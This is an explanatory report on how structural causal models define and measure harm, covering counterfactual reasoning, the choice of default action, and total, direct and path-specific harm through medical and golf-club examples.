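# Total, Direct and Path-Specific Harm in Causal Models

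## Causal models and the question of harm

Most attempts to define harm in philosophy, law and, more recently, computer science rely on a comparison. An act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob is no worse off than he would have been, so by this definition Alice did not harm him, yet it seems plain that she did.

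The story specifies who took the clubs and what Eve would have done, but not what else should change when one imagines that Alice did not steal them. If Eve acts as she would have without the theft, Bob loses his clubs anyway, and the comparison shows no loss. If Eve does nothing, as in fact happened, Bob keeps his clubs, and the comparison shows that he lost the whole set because of Alice's theft. Both comparisons are coherent, but they give opposite answers, so more facts would not settle whether Alice harmed Bob. Anyone asking has to choose which comparison the question is about. Causal models make it possible to state that choice exactly.

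Cases of this kind are much older than their treatment in causal models. David Lewis used them to argue that one event can cause another that would have happened anyway. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that essentially the same examples recur in the literature on harm. In 1986 Joel Feinberg wrote about the counterfactual element in harming. In Ben Bradley's example, a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. By 2012 Bradley thought the attempts to define harm were such a mess that he proposed replacing the concept altogether.

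Two groups brought causal models into the debate in 2022. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, gave a statistical definition that a machine-learning system could use, for instance in choosing drug doses. The example of the golf-club thieves comes from that paper. Later that year Beckers, Chockler and Halpern published the first version of their own definition, which builds on a formal theory of when one event causes another, and in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) they extended it to measure how much harm was done. Both groups use the formal tools described next, but they disagree about how to use them.

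### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that gives its value as a function of its causes and of background factors. The variables represent what the modeller wants to reason about, such as whether a doctor gave a drug or whether the patient recovered. The background factors are all the other influences on these variables, such as the patient's constitution, which the model leaves unexplained. When their values are unknown, the model also includes a probability distribution over them.

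A graph can represent the equations, with an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. The work on harm assumes that the arrows never form a cycle. Under that assumption, the values of the background factors determine the values of all the other variables, which can be computed in turn from the top of the graph.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. It can therefore affect only X and the variables downstream of it. In their chapter on cause-effect models in *Elements of Causal Inference*, Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) give the example that whitening a person's teeth does not change her smoking habits, even though the colour of her teeth may have been a good clue to them.

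A counterfactual combines an intervention with the facts of a particular case. In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) writes Yₓ(u) for the value Y would have had if X had been x in situation u. He defines it as the solution for Y in the model altered to set X to x, with the background factors still at u. Keeping u fixed makes the answer specific to this patient on this day. In Lewis's older theory, whether a counterfactual is true depends on what holds in the most similar possible worlds. Pearl needs no separate measure of similarity, because the equations already determine what changes and what stays the same.

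### A counterfactual in three steps

Peters and colleagues consider a case with only two variables. A treatment for an eye disease cures 99% of patients, all of whom would go blind without it. Because the other 1% have a rare condition, the treatment blinds them, whereas they would regain normal vision without it. The doctor cannot tell who has the condition.

Let T = 1 if the doctor treats the patient and B = 1 if the patient goes blind. Let N be a background factor that equals 1 for patients with the rare condition and 0 for everyone else. The equation for blindness is

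B = T × N + (1 − T) × (1 − N).

Suppose a patient receives a treatment and goes blind. Computing whether he would have kept his sight without it takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. **Infer the background factors from what happened.** With T = 1 and B = 1 the equation reduces to 1 = N, so this patient has the rare condition.
2. **Change the act.** Replace whatever determined the doctor's choice with T = 0.
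3. **Recompute.** With N still at 1, B = 0 × 1 + 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. Untreated, he would have been able to see.

For a new patient the doctor knows nothing about, the forecast without treatment is a 99% chance of blindness. The first step accounts for the difference because it uses the bad outcome as evidence about the man who suffered it. The same steps work for failures to act. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to patients who went untreated and died, and concludes that, in its model, treatment would have saved none of them.

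How far to trust such an answer depends on the equation, which contains more information than any table of cure rates. Suppose that two independent factors replace the single factor N: N₁ blinds 1% of patients if they are treated, and N₀ blinds 99% of patients if they are not. The equation becomes B = T × N₁ + (1 − T) × N₀. Every clinical trial would produce the same figures as before. But the patient's blindness now shows only that N₁ = 1, not what N₀ is, so he would still have gone blind without treatment with probability 0.99. The treatment therefore almost certainly made no difference under this model, whereas under the first it certainly caused his blindness.

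The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses this dependence on how the background factors enter, and adds that the three steps *define* what a counterfactual is in a causal model. The steps therefore cannot get a counterfactual wrong within the model, but the model may not fit the world. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* (Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the procedure assumes a fully known model and noise-free measurements. In the paper's simulations of chaotic systems, slightly wrong parameters could make the counterfactual estimate very inaccurate even when the estimate of what actually happened was accurate. The puzzle cases in the harm literature avoid this difficulty because their authors stipulate the equations.

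### Whose utility, and which patient

The model so far determines outcomes, such as whether someone can see or has clubs. Judging harm also requires ranking these outcomes. A utility function does this by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

Richens and colleagues let utility depend on the act, the circumstances and the outcome, but it always reflects the preferences of the person affected, whom they call the user. The agent may have a different goal and not know what the user wants. In the theft example, the utility function measures what the clubs are worth to Bob and excludes Alice's gain. Beckers and colleagues usually follow the same rule but allow exceptions. When the question is whether a parent harms a child by refusing her ice cream, they think one may use the parent's idea of what is good for the child.

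If sight has the value 1 and blindness the value 0, the treatment lowered the outcome for the man in the eye clinic by 1. Yet the same treatment cuts blindness across the population from 99% to 1%, an average gain of 0.98 per patient. Randomised trials measure average effects well, but they cannot show what share of the people who recovered would have stayed ill without treatment. As Pearl explains, this is because nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment.

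Two treatments can have the same average effect even though only one of them harms people. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so its survival rate is the same. Everyone who dies under treatment 1 would have died without it. But if treatment 2's fatal reaction is independent of whether a patient would have survived untreated, half of the people it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

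Survival figures alone could not show this. In both cases 20% of treated patients die and 50% of untreated patients live, so the share of patients who were killed by the treatment and would otherwise have survived could be anywhere from zero to 20%. Narrowing that range requires knowing how each drug works. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Someone who cares only about how many patients survive has no reason to share that preference. No causal model can resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether harm matters in addition to outcomes.

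The gap between average and individual outcomes also leads to disputes in which both sides accept all the figures. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose automated system reads brain scans more accurately overall than human readers do. The system misses one operable tumour, and the patient dies. Her family argues that she would probably be alive if a person had read the scan. The hospital can grant this and reply that using the system is the best available policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Both sides may accept the same counterfactuals, but, as in Bob's case, they disagree about which one to use in judging harm.

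### The four inputs of a harm query

A harm query is a question about harm specified by a causal model, a utility function, a default action and a set of causal paths. This list comes from Richens and colleagues, who treat the set of paths as optional.

The default action is the alternative we compare the actual act with. It need not be "do nothing", and it can be a policy, such as a clinical guideline. Richens and colleagues compare it to the baseline in a medical trial. "Was the treatment effective?" has no answer until someone specifies a comparison, such as a placebo or the usual drug, and they hold that "Was the act harmful?" is incomplete in the same way.

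Causal paths matter only when an act affects the outcome through more than one of them. The eye clinic example has a single arrow, from treatment to blindness. Alice's theft affects Bob through two paths, because it takes his clubs and also stops Eve from taking them. Eve's response is a mediator, a variable through which an act affects the outcome. The total effect of an act is the difference it makes when all its consequences follow, including those that run through mediators. The direct effect is the difference it makes when every mediator in the model stays at its actual value. A path-specific effect is the difference it makes through a chosen set of paths when its influence along the other paths stays as it actually was.

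These effects become total, direct and path-specific harm when they are measured in the affected person's utility and counted only where the act causes her a loss. The table gives the four inputs for the two cases, assuming that having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob.

| | The eye patient | Bob and the thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Treatment and a rare condition determine blindness | Alice's act determines Eve's; either theft costs Bob his clubs |
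| Utility function | The patient's: 1 for sight, 0 for blindness | Bob's: 1 with clubs, 0 without |
| Default action | No treatment | Alice does not rob Bob |
| Causal paths | Only one exists | All paths, or only the one that avoids Eve |
| Harm | 1 | 0 along all paths, 1 along the direct path |

The mathematics does not determine the last two inputs, the default action and the paths. Richens and colleagues leave them to the practitioner, as statisticians leave the choice of a control group to whoever designs the trial. Beckers and colleagues consider this a weakness, because a modeller who can choose both has considerable room to tailor the verdict. Their own definition avoids both choices but requires a default utility, a threshold of well-being that an outcome must fall below to count as harm. They offer no general method for setting the threshold and expect reasonable people to disagree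 about it.

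## Total harm and the choice of default action

Total harm is how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action, counting all the consequences. Measuring it does not require choosing causal paths. Total harm is also the closest mathematical counterpart of the definition of harm that philosophers discuss most.

### The counterfactual comparative account

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it, and it benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. The standard wording, as given by Carlson (2018), refers to how well off she is overall and on balance. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston (2025) illustrates why this matters with a parent who holds a struggling child still for a vaccination. The parent harms the child in one respect, but probably not all things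 considered.

Part of the account's appeal is that it gives the right answer where comparing someone's welfare before and after an act does not. In an example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, a terminally ill patient is suffering more each week, and the best available treatment also causes suffering, though less than the illness would. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, but the doctor helped her because she would have suffered even more without it. Comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened also explains how death can harm someone who feels nothing, since it deprives her of the life she would have had. The same comparison applies to people who remain well off. A lottery winner who loses half the prize to a thief is still rich, but Richens and colleagues count the theft as a harm because she would have been richer without it.

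The problem is that "without" doesn't specify what the agent would have done instead. Norcross, who rejects the account, distinguishes three readings: the agent might have done nothing, he might not have been there at all, or the world might have been as similar to ours as possible except that the act did not occur. The last reading is close to Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, and it can give badly wrong results. Suppose a basketball coach with a notorious temper chokes someone, and only his anger-management classes kept him from doing something worse. In the most similar world where he does not choke her, he beats her, which harms her more, so this reading counts the choking as a benefit. Eggleston defends the account against Norcross but gives up this reading, because it would count more of a person's cruel acts as benefits the worse his character is.

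Other critics think the comparison often has no definite result. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, argue that if physical processes involve chance, the standard approach to counterfactuals makes the value of any event indeterminate, ranging from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that the problem affects most ordinary harms, and that it is usually neither true that the victim would have been better off nor true that he would not have been.

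A structural causal model can avoid both difficulties. The modeller names the alternative act, and the model gives a probability for each outcome that act might have had. Harm is then an average over those outcomes, so nobody has to identify the single outcome that would have occurred. But someone has to justify the probabilities and the choice of alternative.

### The formula for harm

Richens and colleagues write ā for the default action. Suppose that an agent did a in circumstances x and the outcome was y. Their Definition 3 then gives the harm as

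h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ under ā | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default might have produced. (For outcomes on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure, an integral replaces the sum.)

- **P(y′ under ā | a, x, y)** is the probability that the default would have led to y′, given what actually happened. It comes from the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. The circumstances x are the same in both scenarios, because they include only things that the act cannot affect.
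- **U(a, x, y)** is the person's actual utility, and **U(ā, x, y′)** is what she would have had under the default. Both depend on the act as well as the outcome. A patient who hates injections can therefore lose something by having one even if her health would have been the same without it.
- **max{0, …}** keeps the difference if she would have been better off under the default, and replaces it with zero if she would have been worse off.

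Swapping the two utilities inside the brackets gives the benefit. To forecast the harm before acting, one can average h over the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The two treatments from the previous section, which both raise survival from 50% to 80%, show why the formula includes a maximum.

Calculating harm requires a model of who lives and who dies under each option. Richens and colleagues build one from three independent traits that a patient may or may not have:

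- **Robustness to the disease.** Half of patients have it. An untreated patient survives if and only if she is robust.
- **Resistance to treatment 1.** This affects 40% of patients. Someone given treatment 1 survives if she is robust or not resistant.
- **Allergy to treatment 2.** This affects 20% of patients. Someone given treatment 2 survives if and only if she is not allergic.

Treatment 1 fails only for patients who lack robustness and resist the drug, who make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of all patients. Treatment 2 fails for the 0.20 who are allergic. The model therefore reproduces the two survival rates.

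If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, then the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that a patient dies with it but would have lived without it. This probability is zero for treatment 1, because only robust patients survive untreated, and they also survive treatment 1. Treatment 2 harms patients who are allergic and robust, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

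The benefits follow in the same way. Treatment 1 saves patients who are neither robust nor resistant, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of them. Treatment 2 saves those who are neither robust nor allergic, or 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Subtracting harm from benefit leaves 0.30 for each treatment, which is exactly the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. (A theorem in the paper guarantees this match.)

Taking the maximum separately for each possible outcome, before averaging, prevents one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. Averaging first would offset the patients treatment 2 killed against those it saved, and neither treatment would show any loss, because both raise average survival.

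Whether deaths caused and lives saved ought to cancel is a moral question. *The Application Matters* (2026) describes a literature in which "first, do no harm" means that killing a patient who would have lived counts for more than saving one who would have died. If a death caused weighs twice as much as a life saved, treatment 2 scores 0.40 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, while treatment 1 still scores 0.30.

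### What changes when the default changes

So far the default has been no treatment. Other defaults are possible, and the choice matters most when a patient has died and her family asks whether the treatment harmed her. Richens and colleagues discuss several such patients, but state only whether the harm is zero or positive. The table gives the expected harm in each case, calculated for this report from the three traits.

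| What the patient received before she died | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each row starts from what we can infer from the death. A patient who died after treatment 1 must have been resistant to the drug and not robust. She would certainly have died untreated, but treatment 2 would have saved her with probability 0.8, the chance that she was not allergic to it. If a patient died after treatment 2, we can infer only that she was allergic to it. She had a 0.5 chance of being robust and surviving untreated, and treatment 1 would have saved her with its usual probability of 0.8. A patient who died without treatment was not robust. Treatment 1 would have saved her with probability 0.6, the chance that she was not resistant, and treatment 2 with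 probability 0.8, the chance that she was not allergic.

In the first row, the same death, in the same model and with the same utilities, involves either no harm or a harm of 0.8, depending on the default action. Answering "Did the drug kill her?" requires comparing treatment 1 with no drug, while answering "Would the other drug have saved her?" requires comparing it with treatment 2. In everyday English, "Did treatment 1 harm her?" can mean either.

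The default can also be a random policy. If a clinic normally tosses a coin to choose between treatment 1 and no treatment, the harm to the patient who died after treatment 2 is the average of 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.65.

One could avoid choosing a default by always using the one that gives the highest harm. Richens and colleagues mention this option and reject it for all their examples. In the table it would give 0.8 in every row, so a death that treatment 1 failed to prevent would count as the same harm as one that treatment 2 caused.

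### The omission problem

Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides against it. Bob would have been happier with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account seems to imply that Alice harmed him. Most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. This is the omission problem, which Bradley considered one of the two most serious objections to the account.

Richens and colleagues model the case with two variables, Alice's act and whether Bob has clubs, and a single equation: Bob has the clubs if and only if Alice gives them to him. Alice has no obligation to give Bob anything, so they take not giving as the default. Alice does not give him the clubs, which matches the default, so the harm is zero. If Alice instead works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the equation and Bob's utilities are unchanged, but the obvious default is to hand the clubs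 over. If having clubs is worth 1 to Bob, withholding them now harms him by 1.

Their medical examples have the same structure. A bystander with no duty of care leaves a sick patient untreated, and the patient dies. Compared with no treatment, the bystander did no harm, although he may still have behaved badly. A doctor leaves an identical patient untreated when clinical guidelines call for treatment 1. Compared with that treatment, the expected harm is 0.6 (bottom row of the table). The patient and the disease are the same in both cases, so the difference in harm comes from the choice of default action.

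Philosophers who do not use default actions have tried to distinguish harms from failures to benefit in other ways. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, holds that counterfactual comparisons are sensitive to context, and that this helps to separate the two. In one of his cases, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. Klocksiem argues that Archie was probably never going to part with the hat, so Jughead would have ended up without it even if Archie had not changed his mind at that moment.

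Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, replies that this depends on why Archie changed his mind. If Archie is simply selfish, the argument may work. But if he came to doubt the gift because a pretentious fashion critic mocked the hat, he might well have given it had he not changed his mind, and Hanna is willing to say that Jughead is harmed. Hanna makes the same point about Bradley's original story, in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. The Joker slightly harms Robin by depriving him of a present, and does so only by changing Batman's mind. Hanna argues that if the Joker's meddling harms Robin, Batman's change of mind does too, because it has the same effect on Robin.

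In terms of harm queries, Hanna compares what Batman did with what he had planned to do, while Richens and colleagues compare it with giving nothing. The formula gives a small harm for the first comparison and none for the second. So the disagreement over the golf clubs is about the default action, and more detail about Batman's motives would settle it only for someone who thinks motives determine the default.

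Klocksiem later tried another solution, accepting that Robin suffers a harm but denying that Batman *does* him any. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, object that this solution still implies that Batman's decision harms Robin, which is what critics of the account found implausible. They also think the distinction makes little sense, since anyone who does something that is a harm to Robin thereby harms him. If not giving is the default, Robin suffers no harm, so neither objection applies.

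### Why choosing paths cannot correct a wrong default

Richens and colleagues prove that, in any causal model, total harm is zero when the default is the act the agent actually performed. Replacing an act with itself changes nothing, so the person's actual and counterfactual utilities are equal.

The same holds for path-specific harm. When the default and the actual act are the same, every variable keeps its actual value whichever paths we choose. If a lawyer for the golf shop persuades everyone that withholding the clubs is the default, the clerk will not count as having harmed Bob under any choice of paths.

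In a harder version of the golf-club story, Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who knows nothing about this and owes Bob nothing, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. Alice's choice now affects Bob through two paths, one through whether he has clubs and one through Eve's decision to rob him. If not giving Bob the clubs is the default action, the harm is zero along both paths. Richens and colleagues accept this result and say that Alice again failed to benefit Bob.

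Beckers and colleagues disagree, arguing that causing someone to be robbed is very different from causing him to have no golf clubs, even if neither is blameworthy. Alice's obligations are the same in both versions, so a default based on obligation must give the same verdict in both. This is a good objection to deriving the default from obligation, but it has less force against default actions in general. One could instead compare Alice's choice with giving Bob the clubs, and the robbery would then count as a harm, but so would Bob's not receiving the clubs.

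### The patient with a rare allergy

Beckers and colleagues also object to the default action itself. In their example, a doctor prescribes a standard and very reliable drug, and the patient has an extremely rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the condition being treated. They say the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. But the most obvious default is to follow clinical guidelines, which the doctor did. Since the doctor's action and the default are the same, the calculated harm is zero.

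Richens and colleagues discuss almost the same case, with treatment 2 as the guideline drug. For the question "Was the patient harmed by receiving this treatment?", the right default is no treatment, though they agree that treatment 2 is a tempting choice. The question is about what the drug did to her, regardless of what the doctor was supposed to do. This default gives a harm of 0.5 in the model above.

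They also reject the idea that calling an act the default shows that it is harmless or morally preferable. An act trivially does no harm compared with itself, just as a drug has no effect compared with itself. If treatment 1 is unavailable, giving treatment 2 may be right because it raises survival from 50% to 80%, but its expected harm compared with no treatment is still 0.10.

Beckers and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that different harm queries can use different defaults, and ask what makes a default legitimate. They argue that if any act can serve as the default, the notion has little purpose. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner and say that the context of a question usually implies the comparison. To Beckers and colleagues, this seems to be a return to one correct default per context, still without an account of how to find it. On their reading, Richens and colleagues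 set out to answer whether an agent's actions caused harm, but answer only whether they caused harm relative to a default that someone else must supply.

The original objection fails because the formula does detect the harm to the allergic patient when the default is no treatment. The later complaint is harder to dismiss. A hospital's lawyer who insists on the guideline as the default makes no mathematical mistake, and nothing in the definition rules out that choice.

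### Where a default could come from

The examples base their defaults on doing nothing, duty, custom or standard policy. Each of these gives sensible answers in some cases and absurd ones in others.

**Doing nothing** is the simplest default. It suits questions about what a drug or an intervention did, and it requires no moral judgement. Norcross's main case against it involves a scientist who is about to make a victim suffer excruciating pain. A visitor can press one of a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. Button 0 prevents all the pain, each higher-numbered button prevents less, and button 99 makes the pain only slightly milder than if she pressed nothing. She presses 99. Pressing it benefited the victim compared with doing nothing. Norcross finds this absurd, since she could have spared him completely.

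Eggleston accepts the result and defends it by reversing the case. Suppose the victim was about to enjoy extreme pleasure, every button reduces it, and the visitor presses the one that reduces it least. She has taken a little pleasure away from him, which seems to be a harm even though every other button would have taken more. By the same reasoning, pressing button 99 in the original case is a tiny benefit, even though the visitor behaved monstrously. Eggleston also adds eleven buttons to the original, ten of which make the pain worse than doing nothing would. He thinks it would be strange if their presence turned pressing button 99 from a harm into a benefit.

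This defence is persuasive for a visitor who walks in on someone else's experiment, but much less so for the doctor who withholds a standard treatment, whom this default clears automatically. Engineers have met the same problem when trying to stop AI systems from causing side effects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers three baselines. Comparing the world with its starting state can penalise a system for changes it did not cause. Comparing it with a world in which the system had never acted avoids this but creates other problems. The paper therefore compares it with what would happen if the system did nothing at the current step, which also guarantees that inaction never incurs a penalty. That may suit a cleaning robot, but a medical monitor that raised no alarm as a patient deteriorated would also go unpenalised.

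Inaction can also be hard to define. Daniel Immerman proposed a Worse than Nothing Account of harm, and Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that it faces fatal problems when an agent performs several actions at once. Any inaction baseline needs care in such cases. If a surgeon hums a tune while operating, "doing nothing" removes both the humming and the operation, so a comparison meant to assess the humming ends up assessing the surgery.

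**Duty** works well as a default for the doctor and the shop clerk. It suits questions about negligence, where people want to know how much better off someone would have been if the agent had done what he should. It is less convincing as a general source of defaults. Hanna warns that people tend to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong, and he follows Bradley in resisting this. A falling boulder harms a hiker in the same way whether or not someone pushed it, and a person who justifiably kills an attacker still harms him. Beckers and colleagues add that forest fires cause harm but have no obligations, so a default based on duty would need a separate theory for natural events. Duty also often permits several acts, and then it does not determine a single default.

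**Custom** can guide the choice of default where duties are vague. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. This seems to harm the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always receive them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. Similarly, if a professional golfer has bought his caddy a new set of clubs at the start of every season, the caddy has some reason to feel harmed in the year he gets none. Beckers and colleagues use these cases to set a default utility, but custom could equally set a default action, such as leaving the usual tip. Customs are easy to observe, but they may themselves be harmful. If every surgeon in a hospital operates with dirty hands, a default based on custom would imply that none of them harms patients by doing so.

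A **standard policy**, such as a clinical guideline, is written down in advance, so anyone can check whether an agent followed it. As a default, it is useful for comparing a doctor's choice with normal practice, or a new system with the one it replaces. It cannot show whether normal practice itself hurt someone, as in the case of the allergic patient.

Norcross concludes that no single source works everywhere and that the conversation determines the appropriate alternative. In his example, a father leaves his son half of his estate. Among people discussing the son's plans to invest the whole estate, the will harmed him. Among people discussing how badly he treated his father, and how little he deserves, it benefited him. Eggleston objects that this would allow someone to say: "Yesterday I truthfully called the will harmful, but it was not harmful." A harm query removes the apparent contradiction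 by including the default. The will left the son worse off than if he had inherited everything and better off than if he had inherited nothing, and both statements are true on both days. But this gives up what Eggleston wanted to keep, a plain fact about whether the will harmed the son.

Stating the default does not stop people from choosing one that suits them. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which develops a way to price the side effects of AI agents' actions, writes the default into a contract. For each action, the contract specifies a safe alternative with the same purpose and the least external authority. The operator cannot see the price and then switch to a default that makes the damage look smaller, although the parties still have to agree on a sensible default beforehand. Other formal work takes the default as given.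 *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), for example, measures the harm that an AI system expects from a decision against a baseline decision that the analyst supplies.

It is also possible to do without a single default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm between pairs of actions. If one action does better than another on average, its harm rate is the share of people who would nevertheless do worse under it. This treats all the options alike, but pairwise comparisons can be inconsistent, as *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) points out. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, and higher scores mean better health:

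| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Drug B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Drug C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Choosing drug A over drug B leaves a third of patients worse off, while choosing B over A leaves two thirds worse off. The same is true of B over C, and of C over A. A doctor who always preferred the drug that harms fewer people would therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Comparing every drug with a single default prevents this cycle because each drug then has one harm figure, but the choice of default can determine the ranking. For example, treatment 1 is less harmful than treatment 2 when the default is no treatment, but more harmful when the default is treatment 2.

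## Direct and path-specific harm

Choosing the default carefully does not solve the case of the golf-club thieves. The obvious default is that Alice leaves Bob alone, but then total harm is zero because Eve robs him anyway. A default in which Alice also stops Eve would give a harm of 1, but Alice has no duty to guard Bob's clubs. Using such a default would also mean that every passer-by who fails to stop a thief harms the victim.

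Path-specific harm keeps the obvious default but counts only some of the act's effects. The idea comes from work on causation by philosophers and statisticians, who needed a way to describe causes that both promote and hinder the same outcome.

### The contraceptive pill

In 1976 Germund Hesslow described a contraceptive pill that can cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. A woman who would otherwise be likely to conceive may therefore have a lower risk of thrombosis if she takes the pill. Hesslow used the case to argue against theories that require a cause to raise the probability of its effect.

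Suppose a woman's baseline risk is 1 in 10,000, the pill's chemical effect adds 2 in 10,000, and pregnancy adds 5 in 10,000. If she would certainly conceive without the pill, taking it lowers her overall risk from 6 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, even though its chemical effect alone raises her risk.

Hitchcock (2001), in *A Tale of Two Effects*, argued that such cases involve two concepts of causation. The pill has a component effect on thrombosis along each route, one harmful and one protective, and a net effect that combines both. In *Of Humean Bondage* (2003), he explained when each one matters. Carla is sexually active and likely to conceive, but refuses the pill because it causes thrombosis. This is a mistake, because her decision should depend on the net effect, and the pill lowers her overall risk. A drug company asked for a safer pill would make the opposite mistake if it replied that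 its pill already prevents thrombosis, because it might be able to remove the harmful component and keep the contraception.

Hitchcock thinks that once we know both effects, there is nothing left to discover about whether the pill *really* causes thrombosis. Richens and colleagues take a similar view of total and direct harm.

### Controlled and natural direct effects

Hitchcock did not try to show how component effects combine into a net effect. Showing this requires deciding what value the mediator takes while we measure the other path, and there are two ways to decide. We write Y(x, z) for the outcome when the act is x and the mediator is z, and Z(x) for the value the mediator takes in response to x. We consider a change in the act from a reference value x* to x.

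- The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at a value z that the modeller chooses. It equals Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z).
- The natural direct effect keeps the mediator at the value it has under the reference act. It equals Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)).

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) illustrates the difference with a drug that causes headaches. One patient takes aspirin if and only if he is on the drug, and the drug cures him only in combination with aspirin. If we fix his aspirin intake at some positive dose, he recovers with the drug and stays ill without it, so this controlled direct effect is 1. If we fix it at zero, the controlled direct effect is 0. The natural direct effect of starting the drug is also 0, because without the drug he takes no aspirin.

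Which effect to use depends on the decision. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin alongside the drug needs the controlled direct effects. A manufacturer asking whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches needs the natural direct effect, because each patient would then take as much aspirin as they did before the drug, and that amount varies from person to person. Pearl represents this change to the drug by switching off a path from the drug to headaches. Setting the variable "headache" to zero would also remove the headaches people get for other reasons.

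*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992, calling it the "pure" direct effect. They wanted to express questions such as how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks does not go through high blood pressure. Earlier work on direct effects had used linear models, in which the controlled and natural versions are equal, so nobody had needed to separate them.

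The natural indirect effect, Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)), keeps the act at its reference value x* and changes only the mediator, to the value it would have if the act were x. In the pill example, the woman takes no pill but avoids pregnancy as if she had taken it, and her risk falls from 6 to 1 in 10,000. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because a direct path contains no variable that could be held fixed to block it.

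### From direct effects to chosen paths

Many models have more than two paths, and the one of interest may share variables with others. Suppose X affects Y through the chain X → Z → W → Y, but X also affects W directly and Z also affects Y directly. We cannot isolate the chain by holding Z or W constant, because X affects Y along this chain only by changing both.

Pearl chooses arrows instead of variables, so each variable may respond to a mixture of new and old inputs. The equation for W uses the new value of Z but the old value of X, and the equation for Y uses the new value of W but the old value of Z. The path-specific effect is the total effect of X on Y in this altered model.

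*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates path-specific effects with the AIDS drug AZT. AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. This effect blocks only the arrow from antibiotics to survival, so it is neither a direct nor an indirect effect in Pearl's sense.

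In this example, pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. With the antibiotics arrow blocked, survival depends on the pneumonia that AZT causes, while the antibiotics depend on the pneumonia the patient would have had without AZT. Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a recanting witness because it takes one value along one path and a different value along another. Even controlled experiments cannot in general measure such an effect. Headaches don't create this problem because, in this model, they affect survival only through painkillers.

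### Measuring harm along chosen paths

Definition 9 of Richens and colleagues turns Pearl's construction into a measure of harm. If g is the set of arrows that count, the harm is

h_g(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ under ā in M_g | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The only difference from the formula for total harm is M_g, a version of the causal model with altered equations. The calculation has five steps.

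1. Choose the default action ā and the arrows in g.
2. Use the act, the circumstances and the outcome to infer the background factors, as for any counterfactual.
3. Alter each variable's equation so that inputs arriving along arrows in g can take counterfactual values, while all other inputs keep the values they actually had.
4. Set the act to ā and recompute the outcome.
5. Subtract the person's actual utility from the utility of the recomputed outcome, and count the result as zero if it is negative. If several settings of the background factors fit the facts, average over them.

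If g contains every arrow, the result is total harm. If it contains only the arrow from act to outcome, the result is direct harm. If it contains only the path through a mediator, Richens and colleagues call the result indirect harm.

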